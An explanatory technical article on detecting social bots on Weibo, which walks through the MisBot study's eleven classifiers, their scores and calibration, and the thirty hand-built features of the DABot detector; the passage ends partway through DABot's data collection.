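# Detecting social bots on Chinese microblogging platforms: account features, text and where each fails

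## Bots on Weibo and how a detector is built

A social bot is an account on a social network that does some or all of its posting, reposting, following or commenting automatically. Some bots publish weather data and earthquake alerts. Others pad a celebrity's follower count, push advertisements, or make an opinion look more widely held than it is. For well over a decade, researchers have been building classifiers, programs that sort accounts into bots and humans, mostly for Twitter (now X). Fewer studies cover Chinese platforms, and those focus mainly on Sina Weibo. They rely mostly on the numbers and badges on an account's profile and the text it has posted.

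Sina Weibo, or Weibo ("microblog"), opened in August 2009. Its users write short posts, attach pictures or video, follow one another, comment and like. They can also repost someone else's post, called the root post, to their own followers, with or without a remark. A list of trending topics points readers to popular subjects, and fans of a star or a game gather in communities called super-topics. In September 2026 the site had 551 million monthly and 254 million daily active users, according to 凤凰网's news report on the company's quarterly results, *微博发布2026年Q3财报* (2026). Weibo had reported 578 million and 257 million for September 2025. Users produced an average of 105 million posts, 63 million comments and 197 million likes a day in 2025, according to company figures in Jiemian's *Weibo hits 261 million daily users as engagement deepens*. Tencent has closed its competing service, Tencent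 Weibo.

### What an outsider can see of an account

A Weibo account's page shows its name, a short description that the owner writes, and the number of followers, accounts followed and posts. A badge marks accounts whose identity Weibo has checked, orange for individuals and blue for organisations. Another mark shows whether the owner pays for membership, and at what level. In *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?*, Wan, Luo and colleagues (2024) recorded the same fields for each account in MisBot, their Weibo dataset: the name, the description, the three counts, whether the account is verified, whether it has paid membership, its account type (one of ten), its membership level (one of six) and its five most recent posts.

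A crawler can collect somewhat more. The software directory ecosyste.ms lists one whose sample record, for the founder of the phone maker Xiaomi, shows 22,756,103 followers, 1,373 accounts followed and 14,923 posts. The record also includes the reason given for verifying the account, the date it opened (31 May 2010) and the location Weibo displays from the IP address (Beijing).

Weibo itself has far more data, including which device each login comes from and when. China introduced real-name registration in 2012, and platforms keep the personal data hidden from other users, according to Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023). The exception is the accounts with the largest followings, whose owners were told by Weibo in October 2023 to show their names. If one operator runs two hundred accounts from a rack of phones, Weibo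 could probably detect this from the login records, but a researcher outside the company sees two hundred separate profiles.

Data on who follows whom would be an obvious addition, but collecting it takes many requests. *Fame for sale* (2015), a study of fake followers on Twitter, calculated how many. One request to Twitter returned 100 follower profiles, so profile data on 10,000 followers took 100 requests. Network data required fetching each follower's contacts separately, which took at least 10,000 requests, and Twitter capped the number per minute. Wan and colleagues left network-based detectors out of their Weibo work because the data are hard to get and checking each new account would take a lot of resources.

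Network-based detection might work poorly even with complete network data. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *恶意社交机器人检测方法综述*, a Chinese review of detection methods, that network methods usually assume ordinary users do not link themselves to bots. But many people buy bots as followers, and bot operators take over real people's abandoned accounts.

### What counts as a bot

Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, defined a social bot as a computer algorithm that automatically produces content and interacts with humans on social media, "trying to emulate and possibly alter their behavior". Zhang and colleagues define it by its actions, as a program that can register accounts, write posts, and organise groups of accounts to comment, repost and like together. Neither definition requires harm, and both works include useful bots, such as automatic news feeds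 or the programs that wrote up results at the 2022 Winter Olympics. Neither definition sets a minimum level of automation, so it is unclear whether to count the account of someone who writes their own posts by day and leaves a script reposting a pop star all night. Studies use different thresholds.

A researcher outside the company cannot watch the automation happen and has to judge by outward signs. Wan and colleagues gave their human annotators a guideline based on seven such signs. Only one of them, an "automatically" flag on posts, is about automation itself. The rest describe what the account posts, such as advertisements, repeated text and unoriginal reposts.

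Bots are hard to separate from the "water army" (*shuijun*), the Chinese name for people who are paid to post comments and threads while hiding who is paying. In *Battling the Internet Water Army*, Chen (2011) tried to distinguish these posters from ordinary users. Chen joined a public relations firm undercover and found that it registered accounts in bulk, shared them among the posters, and paid 30 to 50 cents for each post that passed its checks. The posters are human, so they are not bots under the definition used here. But a batch of new accounts that repeat one client's message and then stop posting looks much the same whether a person or a script runs them.

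Studies of Weibo repeatedly find the same few types of bot. The simplest is the zombie follower, an account created or sold to raise a customer's follower count, usually with few posts of its own. In 2011, a thousand of the most basic kind cost less than 5 yuan on the shopping site Taobao. A better grade cost 120 yuan for 5,000, about five times as much each, and came with a photo, a self-description and some followers, all profile details that many detectors use.

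Advertisers post or repost promotions in bulk, often with identical wording. Under Wan and colleagues' guideline, an account can count as a bot if more than 40% of its posts are advertising. Repost amplifiers write almost nothing themselves, so the text on their pages is mostly other people's. They repost large numbers of root posts, on subjects that may be unrelated, which makes those posts look more popular than they are.

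Fan accounts post about a single star, usually with a picture of that star as their background. According to the guideline, the threshold is 80% of posts, and stars buy most of these accounts to look popular, though many may be run by devoted human fans. In an LLM-driven bot, a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) writes the posts or comments. Weibo itself runs some of these bots to comment on users' posts. The model can write new text each time and fit it to whatever it is answering, so these bots may not show the copied wording that exposes advertisers.

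### From an account to a bot score

Both kinds of detector learn from examples. Researchers collect accounts, have people label each one as bot or human, train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. The two kinds differ in the information the classifier uses.

A feature-based classifier takes a list of numbers and categories that describe the account. *BotOrNot* (2016), an early Twitter detector, generated more than 1,000 features from profiles, contacts, timing, wording and the paths posts took, and learned from about 15,000 bots and 16,000 humans. Wan and colleagues' Weibo classifier is much smaller and easy to follow.

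First it puts the three counts on a common scale. From each count x it subtracts the average μ over the training accounts and divides by the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the counts spread:

z = (x − μ) / σ

A hypothetical account has 50 followers, follows 2,000 accounts and has 300 posts. The training averages are about 5,075, 421 and 1,432, and the standard deviations are about 283,146, 584 and 1,374, so the account's standardized values are −0.02, 2.70 and −0.82. It follows unusually many people and posts rather little. The follower value is almost uninformative because a few enormous accounts inflate the standard deviation. Even with 50,000 followers, the account would get only 0.16.

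Each possible value of a categorical feature then gets its own slot, which holds a 1 if the value applies to the account and a 0 if it doesn't. Verification takes two slots, paid membership two, account type ten and membership level six, for a total of 20. With the three counts, the account becomes a row of 23 numbers.

The row then goes to a standard learning algorithm. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "more than 1,500 accounts followed?". AdaBoost trains simple classifiers one after another, giving more weight to the accounts that earlier ones got wrong. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, passes the row through layers of weighted sums. The stretched follower scale should hurt the perceptron most, since a tree only checks whether a count is above or below a cut-off. The result is a score, typically between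 0 and 1, and the researcher chooses a threshold, often 0.5, above which an account counts as a bot.

Detecting bots from profile data needs few resources and works on an account that has hardly written anything, but operators can change that data. Zhang and colleagues list editing the location, filling in the profile and buying fake followers as the usual tricks. They warn that a detector built on profile data alone will do badly against these tricks.

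A text-based classifier takes an account's name, description or posts as input. Learning algorithms work on numbers, so these studies use an encoder language model to turn the Chinese text into a row of numbers. BERT is the best-known encoder. RoBERTa has much the same design but was trained for longer on more text, and DeBERTa handles word position differently.

The model first splits the text into tokens. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so Chinese versions of BERT generally treat each character as a token. The model looks up a starting vector for each character, which is a list of numbers (768 in the standard size), and adds information about the character's position in the text. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, twelve in the standard size. In each layer, every character's vector takes in information from all the others, weighted by how relevant the model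 computes them to be. The character 打 starts with the same vector everywhere, but its final vector in 打车 ("take a taxi") differs from the one in 打人 ("hit someone").

The model learns the weights that do this by training to predict characters blanked out of a large body of text. Researchers get a single vector for a whole text by either averaging its character vectors or taking the vector of a special marker at the start. Texts with similar meanings or styles tend to get similar vectors, so a classifier trained on a hundred skin-cream advertisements has some chance of recognizing a new one.

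Wan and colleagues used BERT and DeBERTa without adjusting their weights, and trained only a small network on top to turn the resulting vector into a bot score. Fine-tuning, the alternative, adjusts the language model as well and takes more computing. For posts, they computed one vector per post and averaged them. Five copies of one advertisement have exactly the same average as a single copy, so the repetition that a human annotator notices at once reaches the classifier only indirectly, if at all. Averaging also dilutes the signal from a single advertisement among four ordinary posts.

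Ensembles combine the families, either by joining the profile numbers and text vectors into one long row and training a classifier on it, or by averaging the scores of several trained classifiers. They still leave out a lot of information. Lu, Chen and Yang, in the outline of a project on hundreds of millions of Weibo posts, criticize earlier research for relying heavily on text and largely overlooking pictures, networks and traces of activity.

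### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a researcher checks 100 accounts, of which 10 are bots and 90 are human. The base rate, the true share of bots, is 10%. A detector flags 12 accounts and gets half of those right:

| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Humans | 6 | 84 | 90 |

Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 6 out of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55. It is closer to the lower figure than an ordinary average would be, so a detector cannot get a good F1 by flagging every account.

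Accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector gets right, is (6 + 84) / 100, or 90%. A detector that never flags anyone would also be 90% accurate, because it would get all 90 humans right and all 10 bots wrong. When most accounts are human, accuracy mainly reflects the proportion of humans.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, but AUC (area under the curve) does not. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one bot and one human. If the bot has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.90. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A high AUC means that the detector ranks accounts well, but its precision can still be poor if bots are rare or the threshold is badly placed.

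A detector's precision depends on the base rate, the share of accounts that are bots. The detector in the table catches 60% of bots and wrongly flags 6 of 90 humans, or 6.7%. If those two rates stay the same, precision rises from 50% to 90% with 50 bots and 50 humans. With 2 bots in every 100 accounts, it falls to about 15%, so most of the accounts the detector flags belong to real people.

The share of bots varies enough between Weibo samples to affect a detector's precision. Wan and colleagues had annotators label randomly collected accounts, and 37% of the active ones (those with more than five posts of at least five characters) were labelled bots. Among the active accounts that had spread the news items in MisBot, their automatic annotator labelled 16% as bots. The invented detector would have a precision of about 84% on the first group and 63% on the second.

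## The MisBot study: eleven classifiers on the same Weibo accounts

Most published detectors are evaluated on their own sets of labelled accounts, so their scores are hard to compare. Wan and colleagues trained eleven classifiers on the same labelled Weibo accounts and tested them all on the same held-out accounts from that dataset. Three used only account attributes, six used only text, and two used both.

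The MisBot study was mainly about how bots spread misinformation, not about comparing methods. The researchers needed labels for 411,635 active accounts, far more than they could pay people to check. They had people label a smaller random sample, trained classifiers on those labels, and merged the best ones into an automatic annotator that labelled the rest. The classifiers' scores are in an appendix to the version of the paper they presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

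Annotators labelled 18,132 of the sample's 48,536 active accounts as bots and the other 30,404 as humans, though they agreed with one another only moderately. Wan and colleagues used 80% of the accounts for training, 10% for choosing settings (the validation set) and 10% for the final test. Labelling every account in the sample "human" would give an accuracy of about 63%, so an accuracy in the low seventies is only a modest improvement.

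### What the classifiers had to work with

The feature-based classifiers were a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a random forest and AdaBoost. All three took the same 23 numbers as input, derived from the three counts and four categories on an account's profile.

One account printed in the study shows how much this row leaves out. It has 38 followers, follows 399 accounts and has 3,842 posts. After standardization the three counts are −0.02, −0.04 and 1.75, so by these counts it is an ordinary account that posts a lot. Its text is more distinctive. The description is "Please don't follow me". Two of the five stored posts are bitter remarks, and the other three start with another user's name, as reposted text usually does on Weibo.

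Wan and colleagues built six text-based classifiers, one with BERT and one with DeBERTa for each of three kinds of text. The first pair used only the account's name, which is often just a few characters long. The second used only the description, and the third used only the average of the vectors for the five most recent posts. Both encoders were general-purpose Chinese models that anyone can download. Only the small MLP on top, with 256 hidden units, was trained to detect bots.

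The last two classifiers, one per encoder, combined everything. Putting the inputs side by side would place 23 attribute numbers next to 2,304 text numbers (768 each for name, description and posts). Instead, the attributes and each of the three texts first go through a small network of their own:

x = [MLP(attributes), MLP(name), MLP(description), MLP(posts)]

A final MLP turns the joined row x into a bot score. This design probably helps to keep the text from swamping the attributes.

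MisBot uses fewer account attributes than some earlier work. *BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023), which shares two authors with MisBot, built a Twitter detector from 26 account features, 14 of them derived from other data, and each user's 20 latest tweets. MisBot has seven attributes and five posts per account, and it lacks account age, posting rate and the ratio of followers to accounts followed. Its text encoders had already been trained on a huge amount of Chinese writing. The experiment therefore compares a short list of attributes with fairly strong text encoders, and a longer list might have done better.

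Two other study design choices favoured text features. The human annotators judged accounts mainly by their posts, so the labels partly reflect what the posts contained. Wan and colleagues also kept only active accounts, so every account in the test had posts to analyse.

### How the eleven scored

The study gives percentages, but counts are easier to picture. Accuracy, precision P and recall R together determine the share of bots b in the test set, because the missed bots and the wrongly flagged humans have to add up to all the errors:

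b × [(1 − R) + R × (1/P − 1)] = 1 − accuracy

For the feature-based MLP, this is b × (0.659 + 0.034) = 0.265, so b is about 38.2%. The figures for every other classifier give nearly the same value. A test set of 4,854 accounts would then contain about 1,855 bots and 2,999 humans, and labelling every account human would be right 62% of the time. The last two columns of the table use these totals and should be correct to within a few accounts.

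| Input and classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bots caught (of 1,855) | Humans wrongly flagged (of 2,999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, MLP | 73.5 | 90.9 | 34.1 | 49.6 | 633 | 63 |
| Attributes, random forest | 71.7 | 67.0 | 51.1 | 58.0 | 948 | 467 |
| Attributes, AdaBoost | 69.5 | 60.2 | 59.5 | 59.8 | 1,104 | 730 |
| Name, BERT | 74.5 | 86.4 | 39.6 | 54.3 | 735 | 116 |
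| Name, DeBERTa | 74.8 | 87.1 | 39.8 | 54.7 | 738 | 109 |
| Description, BERT | 75.2 | 86.6 | 41.6 | 56.2 | 772 | 119 |
| Description, DeBERTa | 75.2 | 80.9 | 46.1 | 58.7 | 855 | 202 |
| Posts, BERT | 80.4 | 78.4 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 1,247 | 343 |
| Posts, DeBERTa | 80.6 | 76.9 | 70.5 | 73.6 | 1,308 | 393 |
| Everything, BERT | 83.1 | 79.4 | 75.4 | 77.3 | 1,399 | 363 |
| Everything, DeBERTa | 82.7 | 79.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 1,369 | 355 |

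The feature-based MLP flags few accounts and is usually right about them, but it misses 1,222 bots, about two-thirds of the total. DeBERTa on posts catches twice as many bots but wrongly flags 393 humans, six times as many as the MLP.

Some of that difference could come from the threshold. An MLP that flags only accounts it scores very highly will have good precision and poor recall, and lowering the threshold would raise recall but usually reduce precision. AUC would show whether the threshold matters here, but Wan and colleagues do not report it. The random forest and AdaBoost are better evidence because they used the same attributes as the MLP and flagged far more accounts. Compared with DeBERTa on posts, the random forest caught 360 fewer bots and wrongly flagged 74 more humans. AdaBoost caught about 200 fewer bots and wrongly flagged 337 more humans. DeBERTa made fewer errors of both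 kinds than either, so the threshold used for DeBERTa cannot explain the difference.

The oddest result is that a classifier can be more accurate using only the few characters of a name than any of the three that used only attributes. But BERT on names got only about 49 more accounts right than the feature-based MLP, a difference that could be due to chance. The study reports a single split with no margin of error, and on a test set this size chance can move an accuracy by about a point in either direction. The advantage of posts over attributes, about seven points or 340 accounts, is too large to explain by chance.

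The ranking changes on F1. The two name classifiers score 54.3 and 54.7, below the random forest (58.0) and AdaBoost (59.8), because they miss six bots in ten. But bots are so common in the test set that even the useless strategy of flagging every account would have an F1 of about 55, with a precision of 38.2% and a recall of 100%. That is higher than either name classifier's score and well above the feature-based MLP's 49.6. AdaBoost beats flagging everyone by less than five points and wrongly flags nearly a quarter of the humans.

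The study includes no analysis of why a name would give a bot away. The guideline for the human annotators mentions names that contain advertising and accounts that call themselves bots, so some bots were probably easy to identify by name. That would fit the name classifier's high precision and low recall, since it would find the accounts with telltale names but have no useful information about the rest. The description classifier shows the same pattern and does slightly better.

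### Why seven attributes were not enough

Wan and colleagues do not discuss why the attributes did so badly. For the MLP, one likely cause is the huge standard deviation of the follower count. After standardization, an account with 100 followers and one with 5,000 differ by only

(5,000 − 100) / 283,146 ≈ 0.017

Changing a category, by contrast, moves a slot from 0 to 1. The network would have to give the follower count a weight about 58 times as large as the verification badge's for the difference between 100 and 5,000 followers to matter as much as the badge. It could in principle learn such a weight, but training starts from small weights, and the researchers used weight decay, which penalizes large ones.

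A single celebrity account could have caused this. The standard deviation is calculated from squared distances from the average, so one account with about 56 million followers in a training set of 38,800 would produce a standard deviation this large even if all the other accounts had the same number of followers. Weibo has bigger accounts, including a news organization with 137 million followers from which Wan and colleagues collected posts. The number of accounts followed and the number of posts have far smaller standard deviations, so ordinary differences in those two features remain visible.

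This is a known weakness of standardization. The *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) warns that it is very sensitive to outliers, which are common in long-tailed features, and recommends quantile scaling for skewed data. *Better by Default* (2024) compared several ways of preparing numbers for MLPs, including standardization, and got the best results from quantile-based scaling with a smooth limit on extreme values. Taking logarithms would be simpler. In base 10, 100 followers become 2 and 5,000 become 3.7, a difference that a small network can easily use.

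Better scaling would probably not have helped the feature-based approach much, however. *Tabular Numeric Stretch Transformation* (2026) describes random forests and boosted trees as unaffected by any transformation that keeps the values in the same order. The random forest in MisBot could therefore easily separate 100 followers from 5,000, but it still reached only 71.7% accuracy, below the MLP. More careful tuning might have added a few points, but the simplest explanation is that these seven attributes do not contain enough information to tell most bots from most people.

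That is plausible given the attributes. In this data, a person who reads Weibo daily, follows 400 accounts and has 40 followers looks the same as a script with the same counts. Operators can also buy followers and memberships. The data lacks the attributes that might separate the two accounts, such as how many posts they publish per day or how many of those are reposts. A tree can approximate the ratio of followers to follows with a long series of cut-offs, but it cannot calculate a posting rate without the age of the account.

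The MLP flagged about 700 accounts, and 91% of them were labelled bots. This high precision suggests that a minority of bots do have unusual profiles. Certain combinations of account type, membership level and following count may occur almost only among bots, but Wan and colleagues did not publish which attributes mattered most, so it is impossible to say which combinations.

It is also unclear whether the attributes contribute anything once the text is available. The combined BERT classifier catches 152 more bots than BERT on posts alone and wrongly flags only 20 more humans. With DeBERTa, the combination catches 61 more bots and wrongly flags 38 fewer humans. But both combined classifiers add the name, the description and the attributes all at once. The study does not include a classifier that uses the posts, name and description without the attributes, which would have shown how much each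 part contributed to the improvement.

### What five averaged posts leave out

The best text-based classifier misses 547 of the 1,855 bots. The study does not break down the errors by type of bot, so the causes have to be inferred from how the classifier works.

One is the number of posts. The human annotators had an account's whole homepage in front of them, while the classifiers got five posts. Consider an account right at the guideline's line for advertisers, with 40% of its posts advertising, and suppose the advertisements are scattered at random. The chance that the five latest posts contain no more than one advertisement is

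0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.34

In a third of cases, then, the classifier gets five posts with at most one advertisement among them from an account that people could reasonably label a bot. With 20 posts, as in *BotPercent*, the chance that a fifth or fewer are advertisements drops to about 5%. Real accounts may post their advertisements in bursts, which would make a small sample even less reliable.

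Averaging also hides most of the repetition among an account's posts, but not all of it. Suppose each post's vector has length 1. If the five posts are identical, their average also has length 1. If they are completely unrelated, so that their vectors are at right angles, the average has length 1/√5, or about 0.45. A network could in principle compute this length from the 768 numbers and learn that long averages belong to repetitive accounts. In practice, this is a roundabout way to measure repetition, which is easy to calculate directly, and the encoders' vectors can differ in length for other reasons.

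Wan and colleagues did calculate it, but only later, when they used the finished labels to study what bots post. For an account with N posts they compared every post with every other and averaged the results:

s = (1/N²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the vector of post i, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When all the vectors have length 1, s is the square of the length of their average. Adding s to the row of attributes would have taken almost no extra work.

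The score might not have helped very much. The gap between bots and humans was small both among accounts involved with misinformation and among those involved with real information, with averages of 0.260 against 0.247 in one group and 0.326 against 0.301 in the other. But the automatic annotator had labelled the accounts in this comparison. If its classifiers overlook repetition, some of the most repetitive accounts were labelled human, and the true gap is larger.

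Repost amplifiers pose a different problem, because the words in their posts belong to other people. An amplifier that reposts ordinary news gives the encoder nearly the same five texts as a genuine user who does so. The amplifier differs in how much and how fast it reposts, but the classifiers have no posting times. The combined classifiers have the total number of posts, but without the account's age it is hard to tell whether that total built up over five months or ten years.

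### From eleven classifiers to one annotator

Wan and colleagues kept only the four classifiers that reached 80% accuracy on the validation set, which were the two that used posts alone and the two that used everything. They describe this as the same standard they set for the human annotators, but it was harder for the classifiers to meet, because they were tested on ordinary accounts, including some that the annotators had disagreed about, while the annotators were tested on 20 accounts chosen because they were easy.

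The next step was to average the four scores, which works best if a given score means the same thing for every classifier. A neural network may give an account a bot score of 0.95 when only 80% of accounts with that score are bots. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that such mismatches were common in the image and text classifiers they tested, with a typical gap of 4 to 10 percentage points. If one classifier's scores are too extreme and another's are not, a plain average gives the first too much influence.

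The remedy they proposed, temperature scaling, changes one number per classifier. Before a network produces its score, it has a raw output for each answer, z_bot and z_human. Temperature scaling divides both by a constant τ, the temperature, and then converts them into a probability as usual:

p_bot = e^(z_bot/τ) / (e^(z_bot/τ) + e^(z_human/τ))

A τ above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and a τ below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. If z_bot is 2 higher than z_human, the score is 0.88 without scaling and 0.82 with τ = 1.329, the temperature of the combined BERT classifier.

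Temperature scaling does not change which answer has the higher raw output, so a single classifier's verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that it is the only linear scaler with this property. But scaling can change the verdict when several classifiers' scores are averaged. Suppose that, for some account, the bot output minus the human output is +2 for the combined BERT classifier and −1.8 for DeBERTa on posts. Their unscaled scores, 0.881 and 0.142, average 0.51, so the account is classified as a bot. With the study's temperatures, 1.329 and 1.129, the scores become 0.818 and 0.169, which average 0.49, and the account is classified as human.

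To choose each temperature, Wan and colleagues tried every value from 0.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one with the lowest expected calibration error on the validation set. This measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

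Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. If a bin has 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9 and 80 are correct, its gap is 0.1.

Eight of the study's nine neural classifiers had temperatures above 1, meaning they were overconfident. The exception, DeBERTa on descriptions, was very slightly underconfident at 0.972. The two name classifiers were the most overconfident, at 1.468 and 1.408, which makes sense because names contain so little text. The random forest and AdaBoost have no temperature because Wan and colleagues considered temperature scaling unsuitable for them. But it could have been adapted, since Mattei and Loureiro show that it can work from a classifier's probabilities, without the raw outputs.

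The exact temperatures probably depend a good deal on the training run. According to Mattei and Loureiro, the usual way to choose a temperature is to minimize cross-entropy, a smooth measure of how much probability a classifier gave to the correct answers. Calibration error is less smooth, since it can jump when an account moves from one bin to the next. In the first version of the study, from August 2024, Wan and colleagues selected the same four classifiers but got quite different temperatures. The combined BERT classifier had a temperature of 1.057 in that version and 1.329 in the later one. DeBERTa on posts had 0.877, which means it was underconfident, and then 1.129. The learning rate and the data split also changed between versions, so the choice of measure may not explain the difference. The later study doesn't report calibration error before or after scaling, so readers can't tell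 how much scaling helped.

That first version also used one evaluation set, while the later version has separate validation and test sets. Choosing classifiers and scoring them on the same accounts tends to inflate accuracy, but it does not seem to have done so here, since accuracy was 83.96% in the first version and 85.03% on the later version's test set.

### What averaging and a higher threshold changed

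| Combination | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Bots caught (of 1,855) | Humans wrongly flagged (of 2,999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four best classifiers | 85.0 | 83.3 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 1,412 | 283 |
| All eleven classifiers | 82.5 | 89.5 | 61.3 | 72.7 | 1,137 | 133 |
| Four best, threshold 0.75 | 81.5 | 97.6 | 52.8 | 68.6 | 979 | 24 |

The average of the four best classifiers has the highest accuracy in the study. It wrongly flags 80 fewer humans than the combined BERT classifier alone, but catches only 13 more bots. Averaging works best when classifiers make different mistakes, and these four all use the same five posts in averaged form. If those posts look ordinary, all four are likely to give the account a low score, and the average will be low too.

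Wan and colleagues cite the 85% accuracy as evidence that the annotator is credible, because it is higher than the accuracy on two Twitter datasets, TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. Accuracies on different datasets are not comparable this way. TwiBot-22 has 139,943 bots and 860,057 humans, so labeling every account "human" would be 86% accurate.

The MisBot study also says that dropping the classifiers below 80% could improve precision, but its own figures show a decrease. The average of all eleven has a precision of 89.5%, which falls to 83.3% when the seven weaker classifiers are dropped. Recall rises from 61.3% to 76.1%, which also raises accuracy and F1.

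The weak classifiers raise precision because most of them seldom give a high score. Five of the seven (the feature-based MLP and the ones for names and descriptions) catch fewer than half of the bots. A bot with an ordinary name and profile but posts full of advertising might average 0.65 from the four good classifiers and 0.35 from the other seven. The average over all eleven is then 0.46, so the bot is classified as human. A human whose posts resemble advertising avoids being labelled a bot for the same reason, so there are fewer false alarms.

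Raising the threshold for the four best classifiers has much the same effect as adding the seven weaker ones. By the figures in the table, using only those four, with a threshold of 0.75 for a random 58% of accounts and 0.5 for the rest, would wrongly flag 133 humans, the same number as the average of all eleven. It would also catch about 1,161 bots, slightly more than the 1,137 caught by the eleven. At that number of wrongly flagged humans, at least, the seven weaker classifiers added nothing useful.

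Wan and colleagues labelled accounts with the four best classifiers and a threshold of 0.75, to avoid calling real people bots. On the test set, this setup wrongly flags only 24 of about 3,000 humans, fewer than 1%. The feature-based MLP wrongly flags 63 and catches 346 fewer bots. Combining text and attributes is therefore clearly better than using attributes alone, even for someone who cares mostly about precision.

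However, the annotator misses 876 bots, or 47% of them. It flags about 21% of the test accounts as bots, while human annotators labelled 38% as bots, so its estimates of the share of bots among other accounts are likely to be too low as well. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the weak recall in mild terms, writing that the annotator "might miss several social bots". They recommend using its output as a first screening and leaving moderation decisions to human experts.

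## DABot: a Weibo classifier with thirty hand-built features

The feature-based classifiers in the MisBot study used seven attributes per account and were right at most 73.5% of the time. More features might improve accuracy. DABot, a Weibo detector from Sichuan University, uses thirty, including many calculated from the timing and wording of posts as well as counts and badges. *A novel framework for detecting social bots with deep neural networks* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2021) reports that DABot is 98.9% accurate. This result can't be compared directly with MisBot's, because DABot's bots came from the networks of companies that sell followers, while MisBot's came from a random sample.

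### What the thirty features measure

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Metadata (6) | Length of the name, ratio of followers to accounts followed, default name, default picture, completeness of the profile, account level |
| Interaction (5) | Average comments, reposts and likes per post, variety of posting devices, share of posts that are reposts |
| Content (13) | Mean and variance of the mentions, hashtags, links, punctuation marks and interjections per post, variance of post length and of the number of pictures, average sentiment |
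| Timing (6) | Mean and variance of the gaps between posts, shortest gaps, longest gaps, burstiness, entropy |

Zombie followers follow many accounts and have few followers of their own. DABot measures this with a ratio:

r = followers / (followers + accounts followed)

An account with 50 followers that follows 2,000 others gets 0.02, and a celebrity gets nearly 1. The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, so one huge account cannot stretch the scale as it did in MisBot. An older public dataset of Weibo spammers, *microblogPCU* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2015), instead divides accounts followed by followers, which gives 40 for the first account and is undefined for an account without followers.

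The account level combines Weibo's verification badge with the user level, which depends on time spent online and login habits. Nearly 90% of the bots scored below 0.2 on this feature, while 80% of the humans scored above 0.2. In a sample with equal numbers of bots and humans, a cut-off of 0.2 would classify about 85% of accounts correctly.

The interaction features rest on the observation that few people respond to a bot's posts. They also include the variety of devices and programs used for posting, which Weibo shows next to a post. For an account with K posts from τ different sources, the measure is

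d = (τ − 1) / ln K

Forty posts from a phone, a tablet and the website give 2 / 3.69, or 0.54. Forty posts from a single source give 0. Wu and colleagues found that almost 90% of bots and about half of the humans scored below 0.1 after rescaling, so a low value alone is weak evidence that an account is a bot.

Thirteen of DABot's thirty features come from the content of posts, so a feature-based classifier can still use text. Most of these features are simple counts. Many bots attach almost the same number of pictures to every post, while people vary the number. Five posts with nine pictures each have a variance of 0, and five posts with 0, 1, 0, 3 and 9 pictures have a variance of 11.4. Variances also detect some of the repetition that MisBot's averaged text vectors mostly lost, since five copies of one advertisement have no variance in length, links or punctuation.

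DABot's counts don't capture a post's subject, so a skin-cream advertisement and a holiday story with the same length, punctuation and pictures have nearly identical features. Only the sentiment score, which rates how positive a post is, depends on what the words mean. A later detector, *TRACE-Bot* (2026), combines behavioural patterns with representations of meaning.

### Timing, and two ways to mismeasure it

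*Discriminating bot accounts based solely on temporal features of microblog behavior* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2016) sorted active Weibo users into humans, bots and hybrids using only the times of their posts. DABot uses two measures from that paper.

Burstiness compares the average gap between posts, m, with the standard deviation of the gaps, σ. The usual formula is

B = (σ − m) / (σ + m)

A script that posts exactly once an hour has σ = 0 and therefore B = −1. Posting at random times gives a B of about 0, and posting in bursts separated by long silences gives a B closer to 1. According to Wu and colleagues, bots tend towards the two extremes.

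The formula in their paper, however, uses the variance instead of the standard deviation and adds a constant that keeps the result from being negative. This may be a misprint, but it matters to anyone copying the method, because using the variance makes the result depend on the unit of time. For random gaps averaging two hours, the usual formula gives 0. With the variance, it gives 0.33 if the gaps are measured in hours and 0.98 if in minutes.

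Entropy measures how varied the gaps are. If a share pᵢ of the gaps has length i, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The hourly script has only one gap length, so its entropy is 0. An account with 40 posts and 39 different gaps has an entropy of ln 39, or 3.66. Low entropy should indicate a bot, but people who rarely post can also have low entropy. Someone with five posts has only four gaps, so their entropy cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39, however irregularly they post. A script could also raise its entropy by adding a random delay of a few seconds to every post, which could make all its gaps different. Rounding the gaps to the nearest ten minutes, for example, would prevent this, but Wu and colleagues do not mention rounding.

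The last two features are the averages of the five shortest and the five longest gaps between posts. They target accounts that post many times in quick succession and then go silent.

### Letting the classifier choose what people label

Wu and colleagues bought 5,000 bots from five companies. Most of these accounts' followers seemed to be other bots, so the researchers treated every follower as a potential bot. They found potential human accounts through a Weibo service that recommends active local users. Between October 2019 and January 2020, they gathered 183,591 potential bots, 228,768 potential humans and 14.9 million posts.

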